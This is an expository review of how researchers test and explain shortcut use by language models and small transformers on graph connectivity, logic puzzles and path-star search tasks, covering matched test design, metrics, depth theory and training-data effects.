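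The 2023 test had only the middle two columns. The difference between them (here 70 − 40 = 30) always equals the effect of structure minus the effect of mentions (55 − 25), so that test could not measure the effect of mentions separately.

As in the 2023 test, the rule "yes unless a node is missing from the list" can't be distinguished from "always yes". Adding another column would not help, because a node missing from the list can't be part of a connected pair.

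Tests with syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, use the same layout. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) combines valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable content, which gives four groups. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that SemEval-2026 Task 11, a public competition, did the same with 960 syllogisms. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the competition's score as accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE, the content effect, is an average of accuracy differences between the groups. With both in percentage points, an accuracy of 90 and a content effect of 10 give a score of about 26, while an accuracy of 80 and a content effect of 0 give 80. A combined score is convenient for ranking entries, but it can't replace the four separate results.

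Matching is easy when a program generates the questions, but matching existing questions can mean discarding most of them. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that pairing reasoning and recall questions of nearly equal length left only 20 examples, so the researchers settled for matching the overall distribution of lengths.

Generated problems need checking too, because their labels can be wrong. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) examined logic problems whose generators start from a proof of a chosen length. In the FLD×2 dataset, problems labelled as needing five steps had a shortest proof of about three steps on average, and only about two steps appeared in every possible proof. Similarly, if a graph generator lays down a five-edge path and then adds random edges, those edges can create a shorter path, so the tester should compute the distance on the finished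 graph.

### Repeating edges

In a plain edge list, the number of times a node is mentioned equals its degree, so none of these graphs can show which of the two a model uses. Repeating some of the lines changes the mention counts without changing the graph. If the list for the two triangles prints (1,2), (2,3), (4,5) and (5,6) twice, nodes 2 and 5 are each mentioned four times, but their degree is still 2.

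The added length might itself affect the answer, so the test needs a control list of the same length. Printing (1,3) and (4,6) three times each also gives ten lines, but nodes 2 and 5 still appear only twice each. If a model answers yes more often to the first list than to the control, mention frequency is probably influencing its answers.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) shows why the control matters. It added hints to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 30.0% when the hint attributed a wrong answer to an expert, 84.9% when it attributed the right one, and 49.9% when neutral filler replaced the hint. Relative to the filler, the wrong hint lowered accuracy by about 20 points and the right one raised it by 35. However, the filler did not name an answer option, so some of the effect may come simply from mentioning one. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also plants cues, by making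 some answer options right more often than others or by adding a passage related to the answer.

### Measuring the effect

Suppose a model scores 90% on ordinary questions and 60% on questions where the cue misleads. Its accuracy has dropped by 30 points, which is 33% of its original score (30/90). Guessing gets 50% on a balanced set of yes/no questions, so the model has also lost 30 of its 40 points above chance, or 75%. All three figures are correct, so readers need to know which one a paper uses.

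Averaging a model's accuracy on yes questions with its accuracy on no questions guards against response bias. If 80 of 100 questions have the answer yes, a model that always answers yes scores 80% overall, but the average of its two accuracies is 50%. The two accuracies are worth reporting separately even when the set is balanced. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) asked models about the order of people in a line, with equal numbers of yes and no answers. When the questions used "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered yes 78% of the time, which can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 70.9%.

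For degree-preserving pairs, the natural measure is the share of pairs with both answers right. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right, while always answering yes gets 0%, as does any rule based only on mention counts. All three strategies get 50% of individual answers right.

A pair score can never exceed the average accuracy, so a lower pair score is not a finding in itself. A model with 80% accuracy on both halves gets 64% of pairs right if its errors are independent, and anything from 60% to 80% if they are not. In Li and colleagues' main test, GPT-6 Astra had 92.57% accuracy and got 85.56% of pairs right. Independent errors would have given 85.28%, so the errors did not cluster in particular pairs. However, 303 of the 321 errors were in one half of the pairs, the tasks where the model should simply have acted.

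Jiang and Zhai apply the pair score to an invariance test, in which the wording changes but the correct answer stays the same. On lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got both wordings right in 56.8% of pairs, only one right in 32.7%, and neither in 10.5%. Its average accuracy was therefore about 73% (56.8% plus half of 32.7%). That average alone would not show that GPT-4.1's answer changed with the wording in nearly a third of pairs.

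When exact matching is impossible, regression can separate mention count from path length afterwards. Here are made-up results for 200 connected pairs:

| Path | Mentions | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Many | 80 | 72 |
| Short | Few | 20 | 18 |
| Long | Many | 20 | 10 |
| Long | Few | 80 | 40 |

The model gets 90% of the short paths and 50% of the long ones right, regardless of how often the nodes are mentioned. Its accuracy is still 82% on pairs with many mentions and 58% on pairs with few. This 24-point gap looks like mention counting, but it exists only because nodes with few mentions usually had long paths between them.

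Logistic regression makes the same comparison when there are many lengths and counts. It fits

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × mentions + β₂ × path length

and β₁ is the effect of mentions at a given length. In this example it is zero. The fit should use connected pairs only. On unconnected pairs, mention counting predicts the opposite sign, because more mentions lead to more wrong yes answers, and pooling the two could cancel the effect. Regression also fails if every long path in the data has few mentions, since there is then nothing to compare.

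### Asking for the path

Asking for the path as well as a yes or no makes guessing easier to detect, because a model can rarely guess a valid path and a program can check each edge against the list. In the ring, the path 2, 1, 4, 5 passes, while 2, 3, 4, 5 fails because the list has no edge (3,4). A yes with an invalid path may be a slip or a guess, so such answers still need to be compared with the mention counts.

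To support a "no" answer, the model can list every node reachable from the first node in the question. In the two-triangle graph, the set of nodes reachable from node 2 is {1, 2, 3}. If no edge leads out of this set and node 5 is not in it, the "no" answer is proven.

Asking for evidence can also change a model's answer. Li and colleagues gave models the same tasks with and without a request for supporting evidence, keeping the format instructions otherwise identical. With the request, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 94.58% to 97.59%, and the share of pairs in which it got both decisions right rose from 89.17% to 95.19%. A model might likewise count mentions when it only has to say yes or no, but search the graph when it has to give a path. A test for shortcuts should therefore include both yes-or-no questions and questions that require a path.

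The checker can also cause false failures. Under Li and colleagues' original instructions, GPT-6 Astra recognised all 720 impossible requests but failed the content check on every one, because it left out a field that the instructions did not clearly specify. With explicit instructions, its share of fully correct responses across all tasks rose from 50.79% to 94.40%.

### Removing one cue leaves others

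A test set with matched mention counts can still contain other cues. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in language understanding, every link between a single simple feature and the answer is spurious. The word "amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but a competent reader would not decide from that word alone, because the review may be sarcastic. The paper defines a competency problem as one in which no feature by itself gives any information about the answer.

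Few real datasets meet this standard, because even a slight bias in collecting examples violates it. Suppose a feature is equally common with yes and no, but collectors discard a share r of the examples where it occurs with no. The answer is then yes in 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples with that feature, or 52.6% if r is 10%. Collecting more data the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it. If the answer is yes in 530 of 1,000 questions that mention node 7, this could be chance, since it is 1.9 standard errors from half. The same proportion in 10,000 questions is 6 standard errors from half, too far to plausibly be chance.

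Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) extend the objection in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* with a toy example that labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but a model can still memorise the four phrases. Balancing the phrases as well would leave nothing to learn. Connectivity also depends on combinations of edges, so balancing every combination would leave a test with no signal.

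Even carefully designed tests can contain cues to the answer. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their ordering questions have a shortcut. The questions always concern the two people at the ends of the line, so a single sentence about one of them can settle the answer, even in a line of 1,024. Juran and colleagues found that making every proof step necessary introduced a new cue to the answer, which they then had to balance. SimpleLogic, a set of logic problems covered later, raises the same difficulty.

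A test of one cue can leave other cues in place. If a model gets nearly all degree-preserving pairs right, it is not relying on mention counts alone, though it may still be using another shortcut. Each additional suspected cue needs its own pairs. Building them is more practical for graphs than for film reviews, because a program can compute any feature of a graph and always determine the right answer.

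A node with no mentions is unconnected, so the claim that every correlation between a single feature and the answer is spurious is also too strong for connectivity. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) objects to treating all such correlations alike, and *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that the right answer does depend on some of these features. A good connectivity test therefore shouldn't require a model to ignore mention counts altogether.

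Designers can look for leftover cues before releasing a test. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes doing this for questions about images by training a predictor on part of the test without the images and scoring it on the rest. For connectivity, the predictor would get the mention counts, node numbers and line positions, but not the edges. If it beats 50% on a balanced set by more than chance would explain, these inputs contain a cue to the answer. Both halves of a matched pair have to go in the same part of the split. Otherwise the predictor tends to give one half the answer it learned from the other, which is wrong, and its low score can hide a real cue.

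The edits can introduce a cue of their own, for instance if every swap turns a no into a yes. Gardner and colleagues recommend in *Competency Problems* that edits change the answer about half the time. Nearly all the single-word cues disappeared in a set of yes/no reading questions where the edits came close to this rate, but the cues remained in a set of film reviews where every edit changed the answer. A connectivity test should therefore include swaps that change the answer in each direction and some that leave it unchanged. In the ring, replacing (1,2) and (5,6) with (1,6) and (2,5) gives another ring, and nodes 2 and 5 are still connected.

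## Why training can produce degree counting

Tests on a finished language model can show that it relies on a shortcut, but they seldom show where the shortcut came from, because outsiders don't know what the model was trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on graphs they choose themselves. Ye and colleagues did this in work they released in October 2025 and presented in revised form at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

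They argue that the model uses degree counting as a best guess on training graphs whose paths are too long for it to follow. They prove parts of this argument for a simplified model. Most of their experiments fit the argument, but some of the failures they report need a different explanation.

### Near perfect on random graphs, near zero on chains

The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer processes its input in a fixed number of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every position collect information from the others. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs, each with 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08, and showed the model each graph only once.

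The model received each graph as an adjacency matrix rather than as text. The matrix was a 20-by-20 table with a 1 wherever two nodes shared an edge, 1s along the diagonal as if every node had an edge to itself, and 0s elsewhere. Each row served as the token for one node. The model output another 20-by-20 table, with a score for every pair of nodes.

Ye and colleagues measured exact match, the share of graphs on which the model gets every pair right. A 20-node graph has 190 pairs, so a model that is right on 99% of pairs, with independent errors, gets a whole graph right only about 15% of the time. The two-layer models' exact match was almost perfect on new random graphs from the same generator, but it fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques.

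A model can score near zero on exact match even if it gets most pairs right. On two ten-node chains, a model that recognises every path of up to eight edges would be right on 188 of the 190 pairs, missing only the two ends of each chain, which are nine edges apart, but its exact match would be zero. A model that always answers yes, or one that counts degrees, would also score zero. The clique result is more informative because all connected nodes in a clique share an edge, which rules out long paths as the cause. However, the average node in the training graphs has about 1.5 edges and a node in a ten-node clique has nine, so the model may have failed because the input was unlike anything it had seen.

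Extensive tuning and extra layers did not help. To find out why, Ye and colleagues first asked whether a two-layer transformer can solve these graphs at all.

### Connectivity from powers of a matrix

Multiplying the adjacency matrix A by itself counts walks. The entry of Aᵏ in row i and column j is the number of ways to get from node i to node j in k steps. Because of the 1s on the diagonal, a step may also stay where it is, so the entry is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k edges apart. In a chain of four nodes, numbered 1 to 4, the row for node 1 develops like this:

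| Matrix | To node 1 | To node 2 | To node 3 | To node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The last entry becomes positive at the third power because the ends are three edges apart. If two nodes are in separate components, their entry stays at zero at every power. A high enough power therefore shows which pairs of nodes are connected, much as breadth-first search shows which nodes are connected to one starting node.

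### How far each layer reaches

For their mathematical analysis, Ye and colleagues used a simplified network called a disentangled transformer. It keeps only the attention operation from a standard layer. Each layer appends its output to its input instead of adding the two, so researchers can trace where a number came from.

The first layer takes the identity matrix I and the matrix A as input. With the simplest weights, attention gives two nodes a positive score if they are at most two edges apart. Each node then collects the rows of all nodes within that distance, and those rows reach one edge further, so the result contains A³.

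The second layer does the same with rows that already reach three edges. Its scores reach six edges, and collecting the rows extends this to nine, so the result contains A⁹. In general, a layer turns Aᵐ into A²ᵐ × Aᵐ = A³ᵐ, and L layers reach 3ᴸ edges. No number is negative, so nothing cancels, and the network answers correctly on every graph whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ. The diameter here is the largest distance between any two connected nodes.

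This shows only that good weights exist. Ye and colleagues also prove that no other choice of non-negative weights does better, so 3ᴸ is the model's capacity, the greatest distance up to which it can decide connectivity without error. For any such weights, they construct a graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 on which the model fails. The proof has two cases:

- **Some layer, on some graph, gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes.** A limited set of nodes and edges is enough to cause this error, at most 12 nodes for a two-layer model. The proof keeps those edges and strings other nodes into a chain of 3ᴸ + 1 edges. With non-negative weights, nothing in the new graph can cancel the error.
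- **No layer ever makes this error.** Each column of numbers inside the network then belongs to one node, and a node's information spreads at most three times as far with every layer. Two nodes 3ᴸ + 1 edges apart get a score of zero, and the model wrongly treats them as unconnected.

For two layers, the construction needs 23 nodes, 12 for the first case and 11 for the chain. The trained models had the same limit, although their weights could be negative. Disentangled transformers with two layers were at least 99% accurate only on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and those with three layers only on pairs up to 27 edges apart. The standard two-layer models also became unreliable beyond 9 edges.

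The ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart, so two layers are enough for both the chain and the clique graphs. The failure must come from what the models learned.

### Other results on depth

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove a related result for a network closer to a standard transformer. Their method doubles the distance over which it can detect connections at each stage. For example, once the network has found the pairs of nodes at most four edges apart, it finds those at most eight apart by looking for a node within four edges of both. Each doubling takes two layers, and the rest of the procedure takes 18. A 32-layer transformer can therefore solve connectivity on graphs of up to 128 nodes, and an 80-layer one on graphs of up to about 2.1 billion.

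These figures describe what some setting of the weights could do. For a graph of n nodes, the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space. That is about two million tokens for 128 nodes and roughly 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the 2.1 billion figure has no practical meaning.

The number of layers needed to solve connectivity grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size, but under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it on graphs of every size. Merrill and Sabharwal show that widening the network is a poor substitute for adding layers, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input size. Letting the model write out intermediate steps doesn't help either if their number grows only logarithmically.

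*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) compares transformers with graph neural networks. Attention can link any two nodes directly, while graph neural networks pass messages only along the graph's edges and need far more layers, a number that grows polynomially with the graph's size.

None of this shows that models learn such a method through training. Merrill and Sabharwal did train models, and the models needed a depth close to what the theory predicts, but the task was tracking a sequence of permutations rather than connectivity. The evidence on what models learn when trained on connectivity comes from Ye and colleagues.

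### Edge following and degree counting in the weights

Renumbering the nodes of a graph should renumber the answers and change nothing else. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer of a disentangled transformer with non-negative weights has this property, the weights split into one part that follows edges and another that computes statistics from degrees.

In a one-layer model for eight nodes, the weights form a 16-by-16 table with 256 numbers. Treating all nodes alike leaves only eight free numbers, because each block of the table can hold just two values, one for a node paired with itself and one for a node paired with any other. The attention score for nodes i and j then becomes

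edge following: a₁Iᵢⱼ + a₂Aᵢⱼ + a₃(A²)ᵢⱼ

degree counting: b₁ + b₂dᵢ + b₃dⱼ + b₄dᵢdⱼ

where dᵢ is the degree of node i plus one, for its edge to itself. The score is the sum of the two lines. The first line is zero for any two nodes in separate components. The second uses no information about which nodes share an edge. Models that started from random weights, with no constraint on their form, moved close to this split during training.

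A small example shows why the product of degrees can't replace the edges. Take a graph of ten nodes that consists of a four-node chain and two separate triangles:

| Pair of nodes | Degrees, self-loops counted | Product | Entry of A³ | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ends of the chain | 2 and 2 | 4 | 1 | yes |
| Two middle nodes of the chain | 3 and 3 | 9 | 6 | yes |
| Nodes in different triangles | 3 and 3 | 9 | 0 | no |

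No rule based on the product alone gets all three pairs right, because the middle nodes of the chain and the triangle nodes both have a product of 9, but only the middle nodes are connected. A rule that answers yes above some threshold also can't accept the chain ends, at 4, while rejecting the triangle nodes. A³ is positive for both chain pairs and zero for the triangle pair.

The degree-counting part also can't distinguish the six-node ring from the two triangles in the previous section, because every node has the same degree in both. Ye and colleagues did not test their models on pairs of graphs with matching degrees.

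The term "degree counter" is also slightly inaccurate for this part. In the capacity proofs, any positive score means yes, and self-loops give every node a degree of at least one. Even the smallest positive amount of degree counting would therefore make the model answer yes to every pair, including pairs with isolated nodes. The answers depend on degree only if the model needs a higher score to say yes. Answering yes to every pair and using a degree threshold would both wrongly link two cliques or two chains, so near-zero test scores on those graphs don't show which rule a model used.

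### What training rewards

Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the model's error on the training graphs. Because degree counting ignores the edges, slightly more of it raises the scores of both connected and unconnected pairs, which reduces the error on connected pairs but increases it on unconnected ones.

In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, the model turns its score for a pair into a probability φ that the pair is connected. Every unconnected pair then counts against degree counting with a weight of 1. A connected pair counts in favour of it with a weight of (1 − φ)/φ, so its weight depends on how well the model already does on it:

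| Probability the model gives a connected pair | Weight in favour of degree counting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

(Each weight is multiplied by how much the extra degree counting would change that pair's score.)

At the start of training, the model gives low probabilities even to neighbours. Connected pairs have large weights, so both parts grow. In a one-layer model trained on eight-node graphs, this first phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps.

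The second phase begins when the model has learned the easy pairs. Edge following alone now gives connected pairs within capacity a probability close to 1, so they hardly push the model towards degree counting any more, but unconnected pairs still push it away at full strength. If all the training graphs are within capacity and many are disconnected, the degree-counting part shrinks.

Connected pairs beyond capacity change this balance. Edge following gives them a score of zero however long training goes on, so their weight stays high and their probability stays low unless degree counting raises it. If the whole graph is connected, there are no unconnected pairs to push training away from degree counting, and Ye and colleagues prove that such a graph always pushes training towards it.

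A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the two forces settle. Suppose that degree counting affects all pairs equally and that the model has already learned every pair within its reach. With C connected pairs beyond its reach and U unconnected pairs, the forces balance when

U = C × (1 − φ)/φ, which gives φ = C/(C + U)

Degree counting grows until the probability it gives to pairs for which the model finds no path equals the share of those pairs that are connected. With one far pair for every 100 unconnected ones, that probability is about 1%, which is too small to matter. With equal numbers, it is 50%. The effect of real degree counting also varies between pairs. On random graphs, it gives higher scores to well-connected nodes, which makes it a better guess than a constant.

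The proofs in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* establish less than the title suggests. The main theorem states that if the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward from connected pairs at the point where training settles, the degree-counting part is exactly zero at that point. It does not derive that condition from the training data. No theorem gives the share of oversized graphs at which a model switches from one method to the other, so the evidence for that threshold is experimental.

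### Choosing the training graphs

If oversized graphs cause degree counting, removing them should prevent it. Ye and colleagues first tested this using eight-node graphs and one-layer models, which have a capacity of three edges. They measured each part's share of the total size of the weights. When they trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the edge-following part's share rose to nearly 100%. It also rose with unrestricted graphs, but some degree counting remained.

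They then varied the limit on the diameter:

| Largest diameter in training | Result on graphs of two chains |
|---|---|
| 2 | Works on the shorter chains but not on the longer ones |
| 3 (the capacity) | Best overall, works on both lengths |
| 4 | Struggles on both lengths |

The model failed at a limit of 2 because its training data contained no pairs three edges apart, and it did not extend its method to that distance, although it had the capacity. Oversized graphs did not cause this failure. To prevent it, training graphs have to include some with paths as long as the model can handle.

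A few graphs beyond the model's capacity did no harm. When Ye and colleagues mixed graphs within and beyond that capacity in varying proportions, the model kept perfect accuracy on two-chain graphs as long as edge following made up more than roughly 90% of its weights. This is expected from the simplified calculation.

The remedy also worked on the standard two-layer transformers from the original puzzle. After training on 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most 9, the model generalised to two ten-node chains, unlike the model trained on unrestricted graphs. It also did better on two cliques, even though the restriction concerns path length and cliques have no long paths. If the original model had failed on cliques only because they look unusual, removing high-diameter graphs from the training set should not have helped much. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* also finds that small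 transformers can learn to search graphs with the right training distribution.

Two results fit the explanation less well. The first concerns the original training set, which Ye and colleagues say contained too many graphs beyond capacity. They don't give the share, but it can't have been large, because models that are unreliable beyond nine edges still got almost every new graph completely right. Hardly any of these graphs are connected, since only about one in a hundred has no isolated node, and the proof that graphs beyond capacity always favour degree counting applies only to connected ones. In a disconnected graph, the far pairs still favour degree counting, but they compete with the unconnected pairs. Removing the graphs beyond capacity clearly made a difference, but it is unclear why so few of them did so much damage when the one-layer models tolerated a small share.

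The second is the failure of deeper models. A three-layer model has a capacity of 27 edges, and two nodes in a 20-node graph can be at most 19 edges apart. No such graph can exceed the model's capacity, so according to the theory nothing should sustain its degree counting. Yet adding layers did not make the models generalise. The likely reason, as with a diameter limit of 2, is that no training graph had paths as long as the model could handle. But a deeper model doesn't need 27-edge paths to handle nine-edge chains, and some training graphs did contain nine-edge paths. Two models can therefore both score near zero on the chains when at most one of them fails for the reason the theory gives.

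### Follow-ups from 2026

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on this work. A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so a user can run more loops after training than during it. Each loop triples the model's reach, as in Ye and colleagues' model.

More loops help only up to a point. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model with three loops on graphs made of eight separate four-node chains and tested it on two separate 16-node chains. The model got every pair right with six loops at test time. It missed connections when run with fewer loops and predicted connections that didn't exist when run with more.

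The second kind of error arises because training leaves the model with a mixture of the true result of following edges and a uniform table that treats all pairs alike. The uniform share is small at the training depth but grows with every further loop. If the weight on the edges is 99% after the three loops used in training, the paper's formula puts it at 75% after six loops, 43% after seven and 8% after eight. Training with more loops reduces the initial bias and widens the range of loop counts that work.

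The leftover bias here is towards yes, whatever the degrees, probably because the graph encoding rescales the adjacency matrix so that every row adds up to 1. The row totals, which the degree-counting part of Ye and colleagues' model uses, then carry no information about degree. The form of the shortcut seems to depend on what is easy to compute from the input. The bias also appears when no graph is beyond the model's reach. Three loops can follow paths of up to 27 edges and the training chains have only three, but the model has to reproduce exact target values, which edge following only approximates after three loops.

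Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, drop two of the restrictions in Ye and colleagues' analysis. Their model reads the graph as a list of directed edges and writes out a depth-first search one node at a time, following one branch to the end before backing up to try the next.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers can carry out this search without the network becoming very wide, but one layer cannot. Distance no longer limits the model, because each written step gives it another pass through its layers. More layers still make the search more efficient. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the model can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ edges ahead before choosing a branch, which is 2 edges for three layers and 129 for ten. They also prove that a two-layer model learns the search from suitably chosen training examples and applies it to new graphs. The architecture is again simplified,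 and the training examples show the correct search step by step, which Ye and colleagues' models were never trained on.

### From small models to language models

Experiments by Ye and colleagues show, independently of the theory, that a transformer can be almost perfect on new problems from its training distribution and have the capacity for the exact method, yet still fail on simple graphs from outside that distribution. A high score on random graphs is therefore weak evidence that a language model follows edges.

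The theory itself is harder to apply to language models. The models it describes read a matrix with one row per node and compute a node's degree by summing its row. A language model reads a list of edges as text and would have to count a node's mentions across many lines. Attention can probably do this, but Ye and colleagues did not test it. They also trained their models only on connectivity, while a language model learns mostly from ordinary text, where edge lists are rare.

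Taken literally, the capacity formula can't explain large models' failures. For 32 layers, 3ᴸ is about 1.9 quadrillion edges, more than any prompt could contain. A language model uses its layers for much besides searching graphs, so its practical reach is surely far shorter. Nobody has derived that reach from the model's depth, so nobody can say which graphs in its training data lay beyond it.

Ye and colleagues deliberately excluded chain-of-thought reasoning, so their limit applies to answers given in a single pass. That limit might be somewhat relevant to the zero-shot prompts in the 2023 chain and clique tests, but not to prompts that made the model trace a path in writing.

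Large models may count mentions because their training included connectivity problems too hard for them to solve by following edges, but this remains a conjecture. One can test it with the two-by-two design from the previous section. If it is correct, mention counts should have little effect on a model's answers when the path is short enough for the model to follow, and a larger effect when the path is longer. If the effect were the same at every distance, the models' inability to follow longer paths would not be the reason for it.

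## Small models trained on other search and logic problems

Ye and colleagues could link degree counting to particular training graphs because they had generated every graph themselves. Other researchers have also generated their own training data, for logic puzzles, path-finding and arithmetic. This lets them compute how well any cue predicts the answer, remove that cue, train the same model again and compare the results.

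These studies found models using shortcuts even on problems well within their capacity, which the degree-counting theorem does not explain. They also found failures that look like shortcuts but have another cause.

### Logic puzzles that contain a cue

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a set of logic puzzles called SimpleLogic. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Suppose the facts are B and C, and the rules are "A and B imply D", "B implies E" and "B and C imply F". Then E and F follow, but D does not, because nothing establishes A. If every rule had only one condition, the question would be whether a directed path leads from a fact to the statement. A puzzle has 5 to 30 statements, each rule has one to three conditions, and a proof takes at most six steps.

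Zhang and colleagues used BERT, which had been pretrained on ordinary text, so they were not strictly training from scratch. They first set the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand so that it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps, which shows that the model has the capacity to solve six-step puzzles.

They then generated puzzles in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out the answer, while the answers-first method labels each statement true or false and then picks facts and rules that fit the labels. Both methods can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic. Each dataset had 560,000 examples, and the accuracies, in per cent, were:

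| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Slips could explain why accuracy falls with every added step in the second row, but not why the model in the third row did worse on two-step puzzles than on six-step ones.

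Training on both datasets together did not solve the problem. The model scored 95.6% on six-step puzzles from the mixture, but 55.2% on a variant of the answers-first puzzles with more alternative proofs.

### Removing the number of rules

One cue is the number of rules. An extra rule can make a new statement provable but can never undo a proof, so the more rules a puzzle has, the more often the answer is true. In the rules-first data, the answer was true for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Graphs have the same property, since an extra edge can connect two nodes but never disconnect them. This kind of cue comes from the task itself, so it will appear in almost any dataset that nobody has balanced to remove it.

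Zhang and colleagues removed this cue by generating about ten times as many puzzles as they needed and discarding the surplus. In the balanced set, true and false were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. These are the six-step results:

| Trained on | Rules-first test | Balanced test | Answers-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced rules first | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

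The original model lost 7.2 points on the balanced test. Zhang and colleagues say that only the model's use of the number of rules can explain this drop. But the model trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points on that test, so some of the original model's drop is probably because the balanced puzzles are harder.

Removing the cue raised accuracy on the answers-first puzzles by about 11 points, but the gap between the rules-first and answers-first tests shrank only from 38 points to 29. The number of rules therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gap. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other, similar cues, which is plausible, but they did not test this by removing any of them.

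Removing several cues together quickly becomes expensive. If the answer is true in a share p of the puzzles with some feature, the false ones have to be numerous enough to fill half the places. That takes 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many generated puzzles as the final set needs. Zhang and colleagues give these figures:

| Features held fixed | Share with answer true | Puzzles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
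| And an average of about 2.7 statements per rule | 97.5% | 20 times |
| And 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

The average counts each rule's conclusion as well as its conditions, and it treats each fact as a rule with one statement. The table covers only one combination of values, and other combinations may be more lopsided. Discarding examples is therefore a poor way to remove many cues.

### Path-star graphs and the "Clever Hans" cheat

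A path-star graph has a start node with several arms of equal length, and the goal is at the end of one of them. For example, the edges (1,2) (2,3) (3,4) and (1,5) (5,6) (6,7) form two arms from start node 1. If the goal is 7, the model has to write the path 1, 5, 6, 7. Mention counts can't help with the first step, because nodes 2 and 5 each appear twice in the edge list.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained a small transformer from scratch on this task, along with a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a non-transformer model. Each model's training set had 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with the nodes numbered at random. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as random guessing among the arms would, or 20% of the time with five arms.

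The cause is that language models normally learn to predict each item of the answer after seeing the correct items before it. When the model has to predict the 6 in 1, 5, 6, 7 during training, it has already seen the 5, so it only needs to look up the edge that starts at 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from his trainer.

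The lookup doesn't work for the first step, because several edges leave the start. The model should trace the arm back from the goal, from 7 to 6 to 5. But once it can predict the later nodes by lookup, they no longer push it towards learning to trace backwards. The only remaining feedback is whether the first node is right, and a partly correct way of tracing back does no better than chance. If the model has to choose among c candidate operations at each of l steps, there are cˡ combinations to try, which is 100,000 for ten operations and five steps. (This is the idea behind their formal result, which depends on further assumptions.)

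To test the explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave trained models a randomly chosen first step. The models then followed that arm to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on some graphs with many arms. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracked the order in which a model learned the parts of the answer. The model learned the start and the goal first, since the question states both, and then the nodes in between. It memorised the first step for the training graphs, but its accuracy on that step stayed at chance on new graphs.

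Two changes to the training helped. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch solved the task, because only one edge leads into each node. The other change replaced the revealed part of the answer with meaningless placeholders, so the models could not use the lookup. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the last nodes first and worked back to the start, but on most graphs they could not fit even the training data.

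The cheat differs from mention counting because its cue is in the answer shown during training, not in the test question. Looking up the next edge is also correct at every step except the first, where the model guesses. Low accuracy on path-star graphs is therefore not evidence that a model relies on a surface cue in the question.

### New training methods in 2026

Several papers from 2026 use path-star graphs to test alternatives to predicting one item at a time. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trained models to predict several upcoming items together. These models consistently did better than models trained on the next item alone, both on star graphs and on puzzles that involve combining numbers to reach a target or satisfying logical constraints. The paper also introduces a binary tree task, in which the path can branch at later nodes too, so seeing the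 previous node is no longer enough to determine the next one.

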